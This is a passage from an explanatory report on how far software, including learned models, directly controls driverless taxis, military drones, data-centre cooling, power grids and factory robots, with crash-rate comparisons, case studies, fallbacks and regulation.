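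Wreckage is only a little more useful, because the explosion destroys much of the drone and, CSIS reports, Ukrainian developers encrypt their software so that Russia can't copy it. Even intact software would show only that the drone had an autonomous mode. Makers have a reason to exaggerate how much their drones do alone, and Bondar suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI. Stressing human control reassures allies and lawyers, so governments have a reason to do it. An investigator checking either account would need the record of who or what selected the target and whether the link was working at the time. The force that launched the drone has that record, if anyone does, and has little reason to publish it.

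## Driverless road vehicles

The public has far more information about driverless cars than about autonomous weapons, because American regulators require operators to report crashes and the largest operator, Waymo, also publishes its mileage. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. These taxis probably provide the largest public record of learned software directly controlling dangerous machines.

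### The levels of driving automation

The engineering society SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels:

| Level | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout |
| 3 | Drives under certain conditions | Takes over when the software asks |
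| 4 | Drives under certain conditions and can stop safely by itself | Nothing, while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Nothing |

The levels describe who is responsible for the driving, so they correspond only roughly to direct control. Even at level 0, a car that brakes by itself before a collision is under direct control for a second or two. A level 2 car acts under supervision, and a level 4 car mostly acts without supervision. Most of the vehicles that come under direct control are therefore ordinary cars with a driver at the wheel, and a count of driverless taxis leaves out nearly all of them.

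A high automation level doesn't mean a car drives well. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source level 4 system called Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track. It had 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. One company's safety record therefore doesn't show how safe another's cars are.

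### A driverless trip

A driverless taxi might be waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic while a cyclist approaches the same junction. In the perception step, its cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) scan the surroundings, and learned models pick out the cyclist, an oncoming van and the traffic lights. In the prediction step, the software estimates what each of them might do next. The van will probably go straight on, but it might slow down and turn.

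Planning software then compares the taxi's options, such as turning now, creeping forward or waiting, and weighs the risk of a collision against traffic rules and delay. In the actuation step, conventional controllers convert the chosen path into steering, braking and acceleration. The cycle repeats many times a second, so the taxi can abandon the turn if the van speeds up. Some newer systems merge several of these steps into one learned model, which can make it harder to tell afterwards which step went wrong.

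If a sensor fails or the software can't find a safe way forward, a driverless taxi slows down and stops, preferably at the side of the road. Engineers call this reaching a minimal risk condition. Stopping is a sensible default, but a stopped car can block a fire engine, and pulling over is dangerous if the software has misidentified what just happened.

A car can also request human help when its software is uncertain. Waymo says its remote assistance gives the car extra information in challenging or uncommon situations. For example, an agent might look at the camera images and confirm that a lane is closed, or suggest a way around a parked lorry. The software still steers the car and can reject the suggestion. The agent can't reliably prevent a crash, because the van in the example could reach the junction before anyone had looked at the images.

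*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars in California made 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, or one every 206 miles and about four per 100 rides. Nearly half the miles had no passenger, so if the stops were spread evenly over the miles, about 2 percent of rides would include a stop with a passenger aboard. The count doesn't show how long the stops lasted or how many cars could have continued without help.

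Remote assistance differs from remote operation, in which a person steers the car from a distance. American crash reports don't separate the two. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that Waymo reports its driverless cars as having no operator, while its former rival Cruise reported a remote operator. Counting only reports with no operator leaves 455 Waymo crashes in the 2021–2024 data and one from all other companies combined.

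### Fleets, rides and miles

Waymo had a commercial driverless service in 13 American metropolitan areas by September 2026. It doesn't publish a detailed breakdown of its fleet, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relays estimates by Bloomberg. The largest fleets are in San Francisco (more than 1,200 cars), Los Angeles (900), Phoenix (500) and Austin (300). Adding the other cities brings the total to at least 3,600.

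Hubbard reports from state regulator data that Waymo's cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day. Waymo has 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, so each gave about 24 rides a day on average. If its roughly 1,500 cars in other states are about as busy, the national total is about 2.6 million rides a month. Herger's headline, phrased as a question, puts the total at 4 million, which seems too high because each car outside California would have to give more than 50 rides a day.

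Waymo's main Chinese rivals are probably the only companies with driverless services of a similar size. Baidu's Apollo Go reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, and more than 250,000 a week that October. In November 2025, Pony.ai had 961 robotaxis and WeRide had about 750. All three run some cars with no one at the wheel, but fleet totals often include cars with safety drivers. These figures are about a year old, so the fleets have probably grown.

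Waymo's American rivals are much smaller. Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat. It began offering some rides without one in January 2026, when it was still using drivers in the San Francisco area. Amazon's Zoox has offered public rides in Las Vegas since September 2025 in vehicles that have no steering wheel. Aurora began driverless freight runs in Texas in May 2025, but soon put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. Waymo also tests with safety drivers. Safety drivers do not prevent every crash, and an Uber test car with one on board killed a pedestrian in 2018.

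Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The figures for five areas (Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta) add up to this total, so it seems to leave out the newer cities. The total a year earlier was 96 million, according to EVMagz, which means Waymo drove about 175.3 million miles in twelve months. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year (the 2022 figure), so Waymo's share is:

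175.3 million ÷ 3.2 trillion = 0.000055, or about 0.0055 percent

This is about one mile in 18,000. Even if all other American companies together drove as many driverless miles as Waymo, the share would be 0.011 percent.

But Waymo's annual driverless mileage more than quadrupled in 18 months, from about 39 million miles in its three main cities in 2024. At that pace it would reach 1 percent of American driving in a little over five years. It may not keep up that pace. In California, miles rose 18 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026 but rides fell 3 percent, and the share of miles with no rider rose from 41.1 to 47.9 percent. Hubbard suggests this happened because the fleet grew faster than demand, cars were preparing for new areas, or a pause in freeway driving spread the cars out inefficiently.

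### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The result of a crash comparison depends heavily on what counts as a crash. The Californian regulator counts any contact, however minor, and by that measure Waymo had 201 collisions in the third quarter, or 6.0 per million miles. Police-reported crashes in the United States involve 3.3 vehicles per million miles, but people don't call the police about most scrapes, so the almost twofold difference doesn't show that Waymo is more dangerous than a human driver.

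*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), by Waymo's own researchers, appears to be the newest peer-reviewed comparison of driverless and human crash rates. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96 percent lower than the human benchmark (95 percent confidence interval, 87 to 99 percent). eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the study also found reductions of 85 percent for suspected serious injuries, 92 percent for pedestrian crashes, and 82 percent for cyclist and motorcycle crashes.

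The company applies the same method to newer data on its website, which nobody has peer-reviewed. The totals below follow from its published reductions and are approximate:

| Crash outcome, to June 2026 | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
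| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo's researchers calculate the human rates by dividing police-reported crashes by miles driven in the same counties. They include only passenger vehicles on surface streets, and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. For crashes with any injury, they also assume that 32 percent go unreported, which raises the human rate by nearly half. Without this assumption, the reduction would still be about 74 percent.

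An independent team has reached a similar conclusion with a different method. *Rise of the machines* is a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of every reported crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers (confidence interval 60 to 75 percent). Its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower.

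The 68 percent figure comes from comparing totals across four cities, but Waymo and human drivers divide their miles among those cities differently. Correcting for this by weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there lowers the figure only to 67 percent.

Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, though that figure is based on just two crashes. Streetsblog NYC (2026) suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistent police reporting. The IIHS figures support this. Injury crashes make up 53 percent of police-reported crashes in San Francisco, compared with 29 percent in Phoenix, so San Francisco's police probably record fewer minor crashes. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76 percent lower than the human rate.

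In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 percent less often, though this difference could be due to chance. Rear-end crashes account for nearly half of the 183 injury crashes in Waymo's data. Abrupt braking by driverless cars may cause some of these, and a comparison that records only who hit whom would miss it. Jang looked for signs of abrupt braking in the crash reports and found none.

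Empty cars explain part of the difference in injuries. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Jang calculates that empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap in how often driverless and human crashes hurt someone. That figure comes from a preprint that used a language model to classify crashes. It also only concerns crashes that have already happened, so it can't simply be subtracted from Waymo's 82 percent. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen about as much as injury crashes. So empty cars probably aren't the main explanation.

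Another objection is that the average human is a poor standard. Streetsblog NYC calls it a "way too low" bar, and Teoh and colleagues accept that beating it doesn't make a car safe, since the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody records how many miles they drive. Insurance data allow a partial test by comparing Waymo with drivers of newer cars, which have better safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that in a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers of recent models.

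There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. The comparisons exclude freeways and come from cities with little snow. They also don't cover Waymo's competitors, most of which publish little or no mileage data.

### What the mileage can't show about deaths

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare its record on deaths with that of human drivers. The human drivers in the IIHS study had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo's vehicles would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over their 271.3 million miles, counting crashes regardless of who was to blame.

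Waymo doesn't publish its number of fatal crashes separately, but its data imply about three crashes with a serious or fatal injury, not counting any for which it couldn't get a police report. Even if all three were fatal, this would be half the number expected of human drivers. But if Waymo were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, it would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15 percent of the time by chance. Having one or no fatal crashes would be much stronger evidence that Waymo is safer.

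Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. It reports that the software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars could save lives, but simulating past human crashes can't show whether driverless cars would cause deaths in ways that human drivers rarely do.

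### Permits, crash reports and recalls

In California, a company needs permits from two agencies to run a driverless taxi service. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) allows the cars onto the road, first for tests with a safety driver, then for tests without one, and finally for public use. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) allows the company to carry passengers and charge fares. Other states have required much less. The federal government does not issue driving permits, and a car that meets ordinary vehicle standards needs no special federal approval to drive itself.

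The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), mostly acts after something has gone wrong. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes that occur while the automation is on or within 30 seconds of its use. At first the requirement covered any physical contact, but in June 2025 NHTSA introduced damage thresholds closer to those for police reports. A fall in reports after that date therefore doesn't show that the cars became safer.

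The reports also contain duplicates and gaps. Several companies may report the same crash, and Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 incidents. Companies black out parts of the descriptions. They don't have to report mileage, so researchers can't calculate crash rates for companies that keep it private.

If a company or NHTSA finds a safety defect, the company must recall the vehicles and fix them. The fix for a driverless fleet is often a software update, so a recalled car may be out of service only briefly, if at all. In December 2025, for example, Waymo recalled its software after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. NHTSA can order a recall if a company refuses, but it doesn't issue or withdraw state permits.

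Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, lost a permit in California after a crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. The car's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown it video of the first impact but not of the dragging. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that employees had tried to play the whole video in meetings with regulators but had connection trouble, and that they hadn't told the regulators about the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless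 operations nationwide within days and recalled 950 cars. It later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty over incomplete crash reports. Its driverless service never returned, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

A better crash record might not have prevented Cruise's suspension, because another driver started the collision and the DMV objected to what happened afterwards. The suspension took effect quickly once the DMV knew about the dragging. But regulators depended on the company for the video, so suspension would be a weaker safeguard against a company that hid a less conspicuous failure.

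In 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The board can recommend changes but can't order them. Waymo halted freeway driving for more than two months, until the end of July. In mid-August, the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego. The board's investigations usually take a year or more, so the commission probably made its decision without the findings.

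## Power grids, buildings and factories

Software has directly controlled machinery in power stations, buildings and factories for decades, mostly by fixed rules. Learned models are newer, and most seem to analyse data or recommend settings. Nobody appears to publish records comparable to the crash and mileage data for driverless taxis, so the evidence comes from surveys, companies' accounts of their own systems and a few well-documented cases.

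### How plant is run

Operational technology is the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. In a factory boiler, for example, a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller adjusts the fuel valve to keep the steam pressure at a target. An operator in a control room watches the readings and can change the target. If the pressure climbs too high, a separate switch with its own sensor cuts off the fuel. If that fails too, a spring-loaded valve lets out steam without any software.

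Engineers keep these protective devices separate so that a fault in the controller can't disable them. A learned model could take over control of the fuel valve without any change to the switch or the relief valve. A driverless car has no real equivalent, because no simple device can detect that a left turn is about to go wrong.

Large sites have several layers of equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published with eight partner agencies on December 3, 2025, sorts AI uses by these layers:

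| Layer | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Spotting anomalies, balancing loads, keeping to a known safe state |
| 2 | Control-room software for one process | Detecting early signs of a fault and alerting operators |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Predicting maintenance needs, recommending actions |
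| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Planning work, analysing exported data |

Direct control is most likely in layer 1, where a small model inside a controller might balance loads by itself. In the other examples, AI mostly analyses or recommends. Large language models typically run in the business layers, away from the machinery. The table includes both established and potential uses, so it doesn't show how common each is. Owners may not know how much AI their own plants use, since suppliers increasingly build it into the devices they sell. The guidance advises owners to make an inventory of it.

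Maintenance shows why so much industrial AI only advises people. Suppose a model monitors 1,000 pumps, 10 of which will fail within a month. It catches 9 of the 10 but also raises false alarms for 5 percent of the healthy pumps, or about 50. Only 9 of its 59 alarms, or about 15 percent, are real. The model is still useful because a technician can check the suspect pumps with a vibration meter and repair the right ones. If the software could switch pumps off by itself, it would stop about 50 healthy pumps along with the 9 faulty ones.

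### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's data centres are a well-documented case of software moving from advice to control. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which fans, pumps and chillers remove. These machines affect one another, so the cheapest combination of settings changes with the weather and the servers' workload.

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings to the operators, who decided whether to use them. DeepMind announced that it had cut the cooling bill by 40 percent. In 2018, Google let the software change the settings itself, as Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe. It works in a cycle:

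1. Every five minutes, software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software rules out actions that break the operators' safety limits or whose effects it can't predict with confidence. It then picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. The data centre's own control system checks the command against a second set of limits and carries it out.

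Operators can turn off AI control at any time, and the site then goes back to conventional rules. If the system breaks a safety limit, it switches to a neutral state, making the change gradually to avoid jolting the equipment.

MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) describes the software as managing the cooling "all by itself", while Gamble and Gao emphasise expert supervision. Both descriptions are accurate. On the five-step scale, the system went from recommendation to action under supervision, skipping action after approval.

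The operators asked for the change. They told the developers that the recommendations had taught them better practices, such as spreading the work over more machines, but took too much effort and supervision to carry out. The process was slow enough for people to act on advice, but one action every five minutes would mean approving and entering settings by hand 288 times a day.

Under direct control, savings rose from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to an increase in training data from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. One operator said the software had learned to use winter weather to make colder water, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

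The direct controller saved less than the advisory system (30 percent versus 40 percent), probably in part because Google limited the controller to a narrower range of settings for safety. The two figures may also come from different sites and baselines. Both are Google's own measurements and apply only to cooling energy. If cooling took 10 percent of a site's electricity, a 30 percent saving would reduce the site's total use by 3 percent.

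### Other buildings and plants

Google doesn't appear to have published how many of its data centres now use the controller, or how much it saves today. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) reported that another learned controller could safely regulate temperature and airflow on a Google server floor within a few hours. Google later tested a similar approach with the equipment maker Trane in two commercial buildings, where it saved about 9 and 13 percent of cooling energy. These smaller savings may be closer to what is achievable in an ordinary building. Jim Gao left to co-found Phaidra, which sells AI controllers for data centres and other industrial sites.

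Meta reported in 2024 that a learned controller had cut supply-fan energy use by 20 percent and water use by 4 percent in one of its data-centre regions. In Japan, the automation company Yokogawa let a learned controller run part of a chemical plant for 35 days in 2022. It adjusted distillation-column valves that operators had set by hand because conventional controllers couldn't handle them well. The plant's owner adopted the learned controller permanently the following year.

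The most common learned controllers in buildings may be simple devices like the Nest thermostat. On sale since 2011, it learns when residents like their home warm and sets the heating automatically.

Mistakes in building control matter more in a hospital than in an office, because a ventilation fault in an operating theatre can endanger a patient, while an office that gets too warm is a nuisance. The American Hospital Association (2025) says the CISA guidance can help hospitals that want to use AI in energy control, ventilation and life-safety systems.

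### Electricity grids

Surveys suggest that electricity companies use AI widely, mainly for forecasting and maintenance. In L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out*, 62 percent of utilities use it to forecast demand and 53 percent to predict maintenance or monitor equipment. T&D World's *Deloitte* reports that all 60 American utilities in an April 2026 survey were piloting or deploying traditional AI. The most mature uses were inspecting equipment, monitoring its condition, detecting faults early and managing outages.

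The same survey found that 42 percent of the companies, or about 25, were piloting or deploying "physical AI". That figure includes pilots and could include drones that inspect power lines, so it isn't the share of American grids on which AI switches equipment.

The pattern is similar at ERCOT, which runs the grid that carries about 90 percent of the electricity used in Texas. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists machine learning tools, as of August 2025, that make forecasts or check prices but do not control equipment. One pair forecasts how full the grid's batteries will be and how much power large, flexible customers will use, from two hours to a week ahead. Another tool, still in development, looks for errors in market prices, some of which could otherwise stay hidden for more than six months.

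ERCOT lists real-time optimisation as a potential use of machine learning, which would only speed up a calculation of how power should flow if a line or power station failed. ERCOT says adoption has been slow partly because the models' decisions are hard to explain. It also cites scattered and incomplete data, a shortage of staff trained in machine learning, and security rules that limit its use of cloud computing.

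Conventional market software sends power stations on ERCOT's grid new output targets every five minutes, and other software makes smaller corrections every few seconds. A learned forecast can therefore affect equipment indirectly if dispatch software uses it. *Special Report for SC C2 Power System Operation and Control* (Oliveira, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), a review for the engineers' association CIGRE, describes a case at MISO, which runs a large grid in the central United States. A learned model forecasts how uncertain supply and demand will be, and MISO uses the result to set how much spare capacity the market must hold. The model therefore influences which power stations stand ready, though it doesn't operate any of them.

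The review also covers a voltage controller in Japan's Nagano region. Although it is called a controller, its learned part only recommends settings. The system adjusted generators' voltage more flexibly, which kept voltages within their targets with much less switching of other equipment. Another tool uses a language model to help operators search alarms, but restricts it to query templates that engineers have checked.

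An islanding scheme in Mumbai can automatically open circuit breakers to separate the city from the surrounding grid, then balance supply and demand within the city. A system in the Russian grid automatically adjusts wind and hydroelectric plants across several regions. Both directly control equipment, but Oliveira and colleagues don't describe either as using machine learning.

The AI in the CIGRE papers mostly advises, as one would expect because CIGRE had asked for papers on AI "for enhancing decision support". But other industry groups also expect AI to play a mainly supporting role. *Electric utilities can use AI to improve service*, from Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative, reports that about 70 utility and technology specialists met in late 2025 and agreed that the near-term opportunity was to help engineers and operators work faster, not to replace them. Aguirre and Skinner, in *Market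 Insight*, expect AI in grid operations to advance "only through augmentation and strategic selection". ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European transmission operators, has asked the European Commission for mechanisms that guarantee AI will support control-room operators without displacing their oversight.

These sources mainly cover control rooms, and learned control may be more common in equipment at the edges of the grid, such as batteries and car chargers. Tesla's Autobidder software, for example, automatically offers battery capacity on electricity markets, and the resulting trades determine when a battery charges or discharges.

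### Why slow processes can wait for advice

Advice is useful only if a person can notice a problem, choose a response and carry it out before the damage happens. The time available is roughly the distance to the danger limit divided by the speed at which the process approaches it. Suppose the cooling fails in a server room at 24°C, its servers start shutting down at 32°C, and the air warms by half a degree a minute:

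8°C ÷ 0.5°C per minute = 16 minutes

An operator who needs one minute to notice that the cooling has stopped, five to find the cause and two to restart it has eight minutes to spare. In a room packed with more powerful servers, the air might warm by two degrees a minute. The operator would then have only four minutes to do these eight minutes of work, so the same cooling system would need an automatic response.

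The electricity grid has both slow and fast processes. These times are approximate:

| Task | Time available | What usually acts | Usual role of learned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating a short circuit | A tenth of a second | Protective relay and circuit breaker | Diagnosing the fault afterwards |
| Making up for a lost power station | Seconds | Automatic controls on generators and batteries | Little |
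| Matching supply to demand | Minutes | Dispatch software, with operators watching | Forecasting |
| Adjusting voltage across a region | Minutes | Operators and automatic regulators | Recommending settings |
| Planning repairs | Days to months | Maintenance staff | Predicting failures |

A breaker may have to open within a tenth of a second, too quickly for an operator to approve it. Many of the fastest tasks like this already have simple automatic controls that work well, so a learned model has little to add. For example, a relay can recognise a short circuit from a surge in current, and engineers can test this rule thoroughly. CISA also cautions that AI may be too slow for the strict timing that some equipment requires, especially if it takes part in control.

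Learned control is more useful when a process changes over minutes and involves too many settings for simple rules, as cooling does. The slow pace also leaves time for an operator to step in or a fallback to take over. Voltage control is also fairly slow and complicated, so it may be one of the next grid tasks where AI systems go from advising operators to controlling equipment. Errors can do much more harm than in cooling, though, because poor voltage control can contribute to a blackout.

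### Factory robots

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in use worldwide at the end of 2024 and 542,000 new installations that year. All of these machines are under direct control. But a robot qualifies as industrial if it is automatic and reprogrammable, whether or not it uses a learned model.

A typical welding robot repeats a path that an engineer programmed. The car body arrives in the same place each time, so the robot doesn't need to recognise anything. Learned models are more useful when parts arrive jumbled together. A camera photographs a bin of metal brackets, and the model finds one that the robot can reach and chooses where to grip it. A conventional controller then moves the arm there. This is direct learned control, because the model's output determines where the arm goes.

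A factory might also use a learned model to inspect finished welds and flag the bad ones for a worker. This is analysis rather than control, even if the camera is mounted on a robot. A survey that asks manufacturers whether they have "AI robots" could easily combine the two.

No one seems to have a reliable count of the industrial robots that run on learned models. There would be about 47,000 if they made up 1 percent of all industrial robots, or 466,000 at 10 percent. The share is probably higher among newer robots. Probably only a few industrial robots run on vision-language-action models, which may not yet be reliable enough for most factory work. Public tools that connect AI agents to industrial work are also rare.

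The federation's industrial total excludes most of Amazon's mobile warehouse robots. Amazon said in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, and that a learned model called DeepFleet would coordinate the fleet's movements and cut travel time by 10 percent. One model could influence the routes of hundreds of thousands of machines, although other software controls their wheels.

### Limits and fallbacks

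Google's local check is a hard limit outside the model. If the software sends a command to cool water to 3°C and the site's minimum is 6°C, the local controller can reject it, regardless of the model's confidence. Similarly, opening the gate in a factory robot's safety fence cuts power to the arm. Both safeguards are easier to test than the model because they don't require anyone to understand how it works.

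A hard limit prevents only what engineers thought to restrict. Software could wear out a pump within weeks by switching it on and off every five minutes, even if every command stayed within the permitted range. Engineers can prevent this by also limiting how often the pump may start. A faulty sensor is harder to deal with, because the model and the local check may both rely on it. CISA recommends using alternative sensors and setting thresholds at which a person has to step in.

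The guidance advises owners to limit how much AI actively controls plant equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

The guidance also recommends sending data out of the plant network for AI to analyse, without giving the AI lasting access to it. This is a strong safeguard for forecasting or maintenance, because a hacked or mistaken model has no way to send commands to the plant. It can't work for a controller like Google's, which has to send commands back in. The guidance is voluntary, and there seem to be no figures on how many owners follow it.

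It also advises owners to keep a fallback to conventional automation or manual operation, and to decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before they switch. In a data centre, going back to the old control rules only uses more energy for a while. But owners have to maintain a fallback, and manual operation requires practised staff. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose these skills. Idaho National Laboratory's *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* raises the related concern that people may stop understanding the grid on which the AI depends.

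The European Union's AI Act will make some safeguards compulsory. It classifies AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's examples include systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, make the system robust against errors and allow for human oversight. People must be able to override or stop the system, but they don't have to approve each action, so AI can still legally control equipment directly under human supervision.

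The Act is less clear about software whose main purpose is efficiency. Its definition of a safety component includes parts whose failure endangers people or property, even if, like a cooling optimiser, they aren't there to protect anyone. The operator of a data centre with independent temperature limits could argue that an optimiser failure would only waste energy, but that argument would be weaker for a learned controller on a gas network.

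These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. Systems already on the market when the duties start are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. Industrial equipment often stays in service for decades, so a controller that a plant installs in 2027 could run for a long time without having to meet these requirements.

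## Why armed forces are moving toward autonomous control

Data centre operators can choose when to let software take over the cooling, but an army whose enemy jams its radio links and shortens its time to react may have to choose between a weapon that acts by itself and one that doesn't act at all. A shortage of operators, cheap mass production and fear of rivals also push armed forces toward letting software control equipment directly. Only some of these pressures are reasons to let software choose targets.

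### Lost links and short engagements

When a remotely piloted drone loses its link, it can crash, fly home, wait or finish the attack by itself. If a person has to approve each target, a drone that loses its link before the approval can't attack. Jamming is the best-known cause, but the curve of the Earth also blocks signals. Over flat ground, the greatest distance in kilometres at which two antennas can communicate is roughly

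4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are their heights in metres. A pilot with a 10-metre mast can control a drone flying at 50 metres from up to 42 kilometres away. When the drone dives to 2 metres to hit a truck, the range falls to about 19 kilometres. In an attack on a truck 30 kilometres away, the pilot therefore loses the drone during the dive even if nobody is jamming it.

Terminal guidance solves the problem of a lost link if the pilot has marked the target before the dive. Relay drones can pass the signal on, and Russia's fibre-optic cables avoid radio. In each case, a person still chooses the target. Losing the link is only a reason to let software choose if the drone has to find its target afterwards, as on a long flight behind enemy lines.

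When an engagement is very short, nobody has time to use even a working link. At a Senate hearing on May 19, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, described a planned space-based interceptor that might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile releases decoys, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. If, for example, detecting and tracking the missile took 30 seconds and the interceptor needed 50 to reach it, a person would have ten seconds to decide, which is too little to check much. A commander could instead set the rule for firing days earlier, as with the Patriot's automatic mode.

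In that example, the enemy's missile sets the time limit. An army attacking a building mostly sets its own pace. The haste before the Minab strike reportedly came from American orders, and the building would still have been there a week later. Many calls for speed are also calls for faster advice. Colonel Arlon Smith, who directs a Marine Corps data project called Dynamis, describes sharing data "at machine speeds" as a "warfighting imperative", and software can share data without firing a weapon.

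### Pilots and cheap drones

Suppose a force wants 1,000 drones in the air at once. With one pilot each, it needs 1,000 pilots. If software flies the drones and one person supervises 20 of them, it needs 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50 supervisors. The ratio of 20 is an assumption, and the saving shrinks once the rest of the crew counts too. With the three to six people that CSIS counts for a typical strike, each drone has two to five crew members besides the pilot:

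| Who counts | One pilot per drone | One supervisor per 20 drones | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots or supervisors only | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |
| Two other crew members per drone | 3,000 | 2,050 | 32% |
| Five other crew members per drone | 6,000 | 5,050 | 16% |

A force that automates only the flying therefore still needs most of its people. To reduce staff further, it would have to automate other jobs, such as preparing the payload, watching the sensor feeds and deciding whether to engage. The calculation also holds only if all the drones fly at the same time. If each pilot can fly ten drones a day, one after another, 100 pilots can use 1,000 a day without autonomy.

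A supervisor's workload also limits the ratio of drones to supervisors. If each of the 20 drones finds a possible target every ten minutes, and the supervisor takes 30 seconds to judge each one, judging them all takes the full ten minutes. Drones that find targets at the same moment have to wait. The force could give each supervisor fewer drones or allow less time per target. It could also let the drones attack unless the supervisor objects, which would turn action after approval into action under supervision. A staffing target can therefore unintentionally change who makes the decision to attack.

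Cheap production worsens the shortage of drone pilots, because factories can build drones faster than armies can train people to fly them. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million and a Shahed-type drone a few tens of thousands, so defenders also save a great deal by using small interceptor drones instead of Patriots, but someone or something has to steer each one.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has credited cheap computing and commercial manufacturing with the spread of "low-cost, high-precision strike". Drones account for about 70 percent of Russian casualties, according to the Reuters report that quotes him, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, published in The Straits Times. This is good evidence that cheap drones are effective, though people still steer most of them.

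### What rivals are doing

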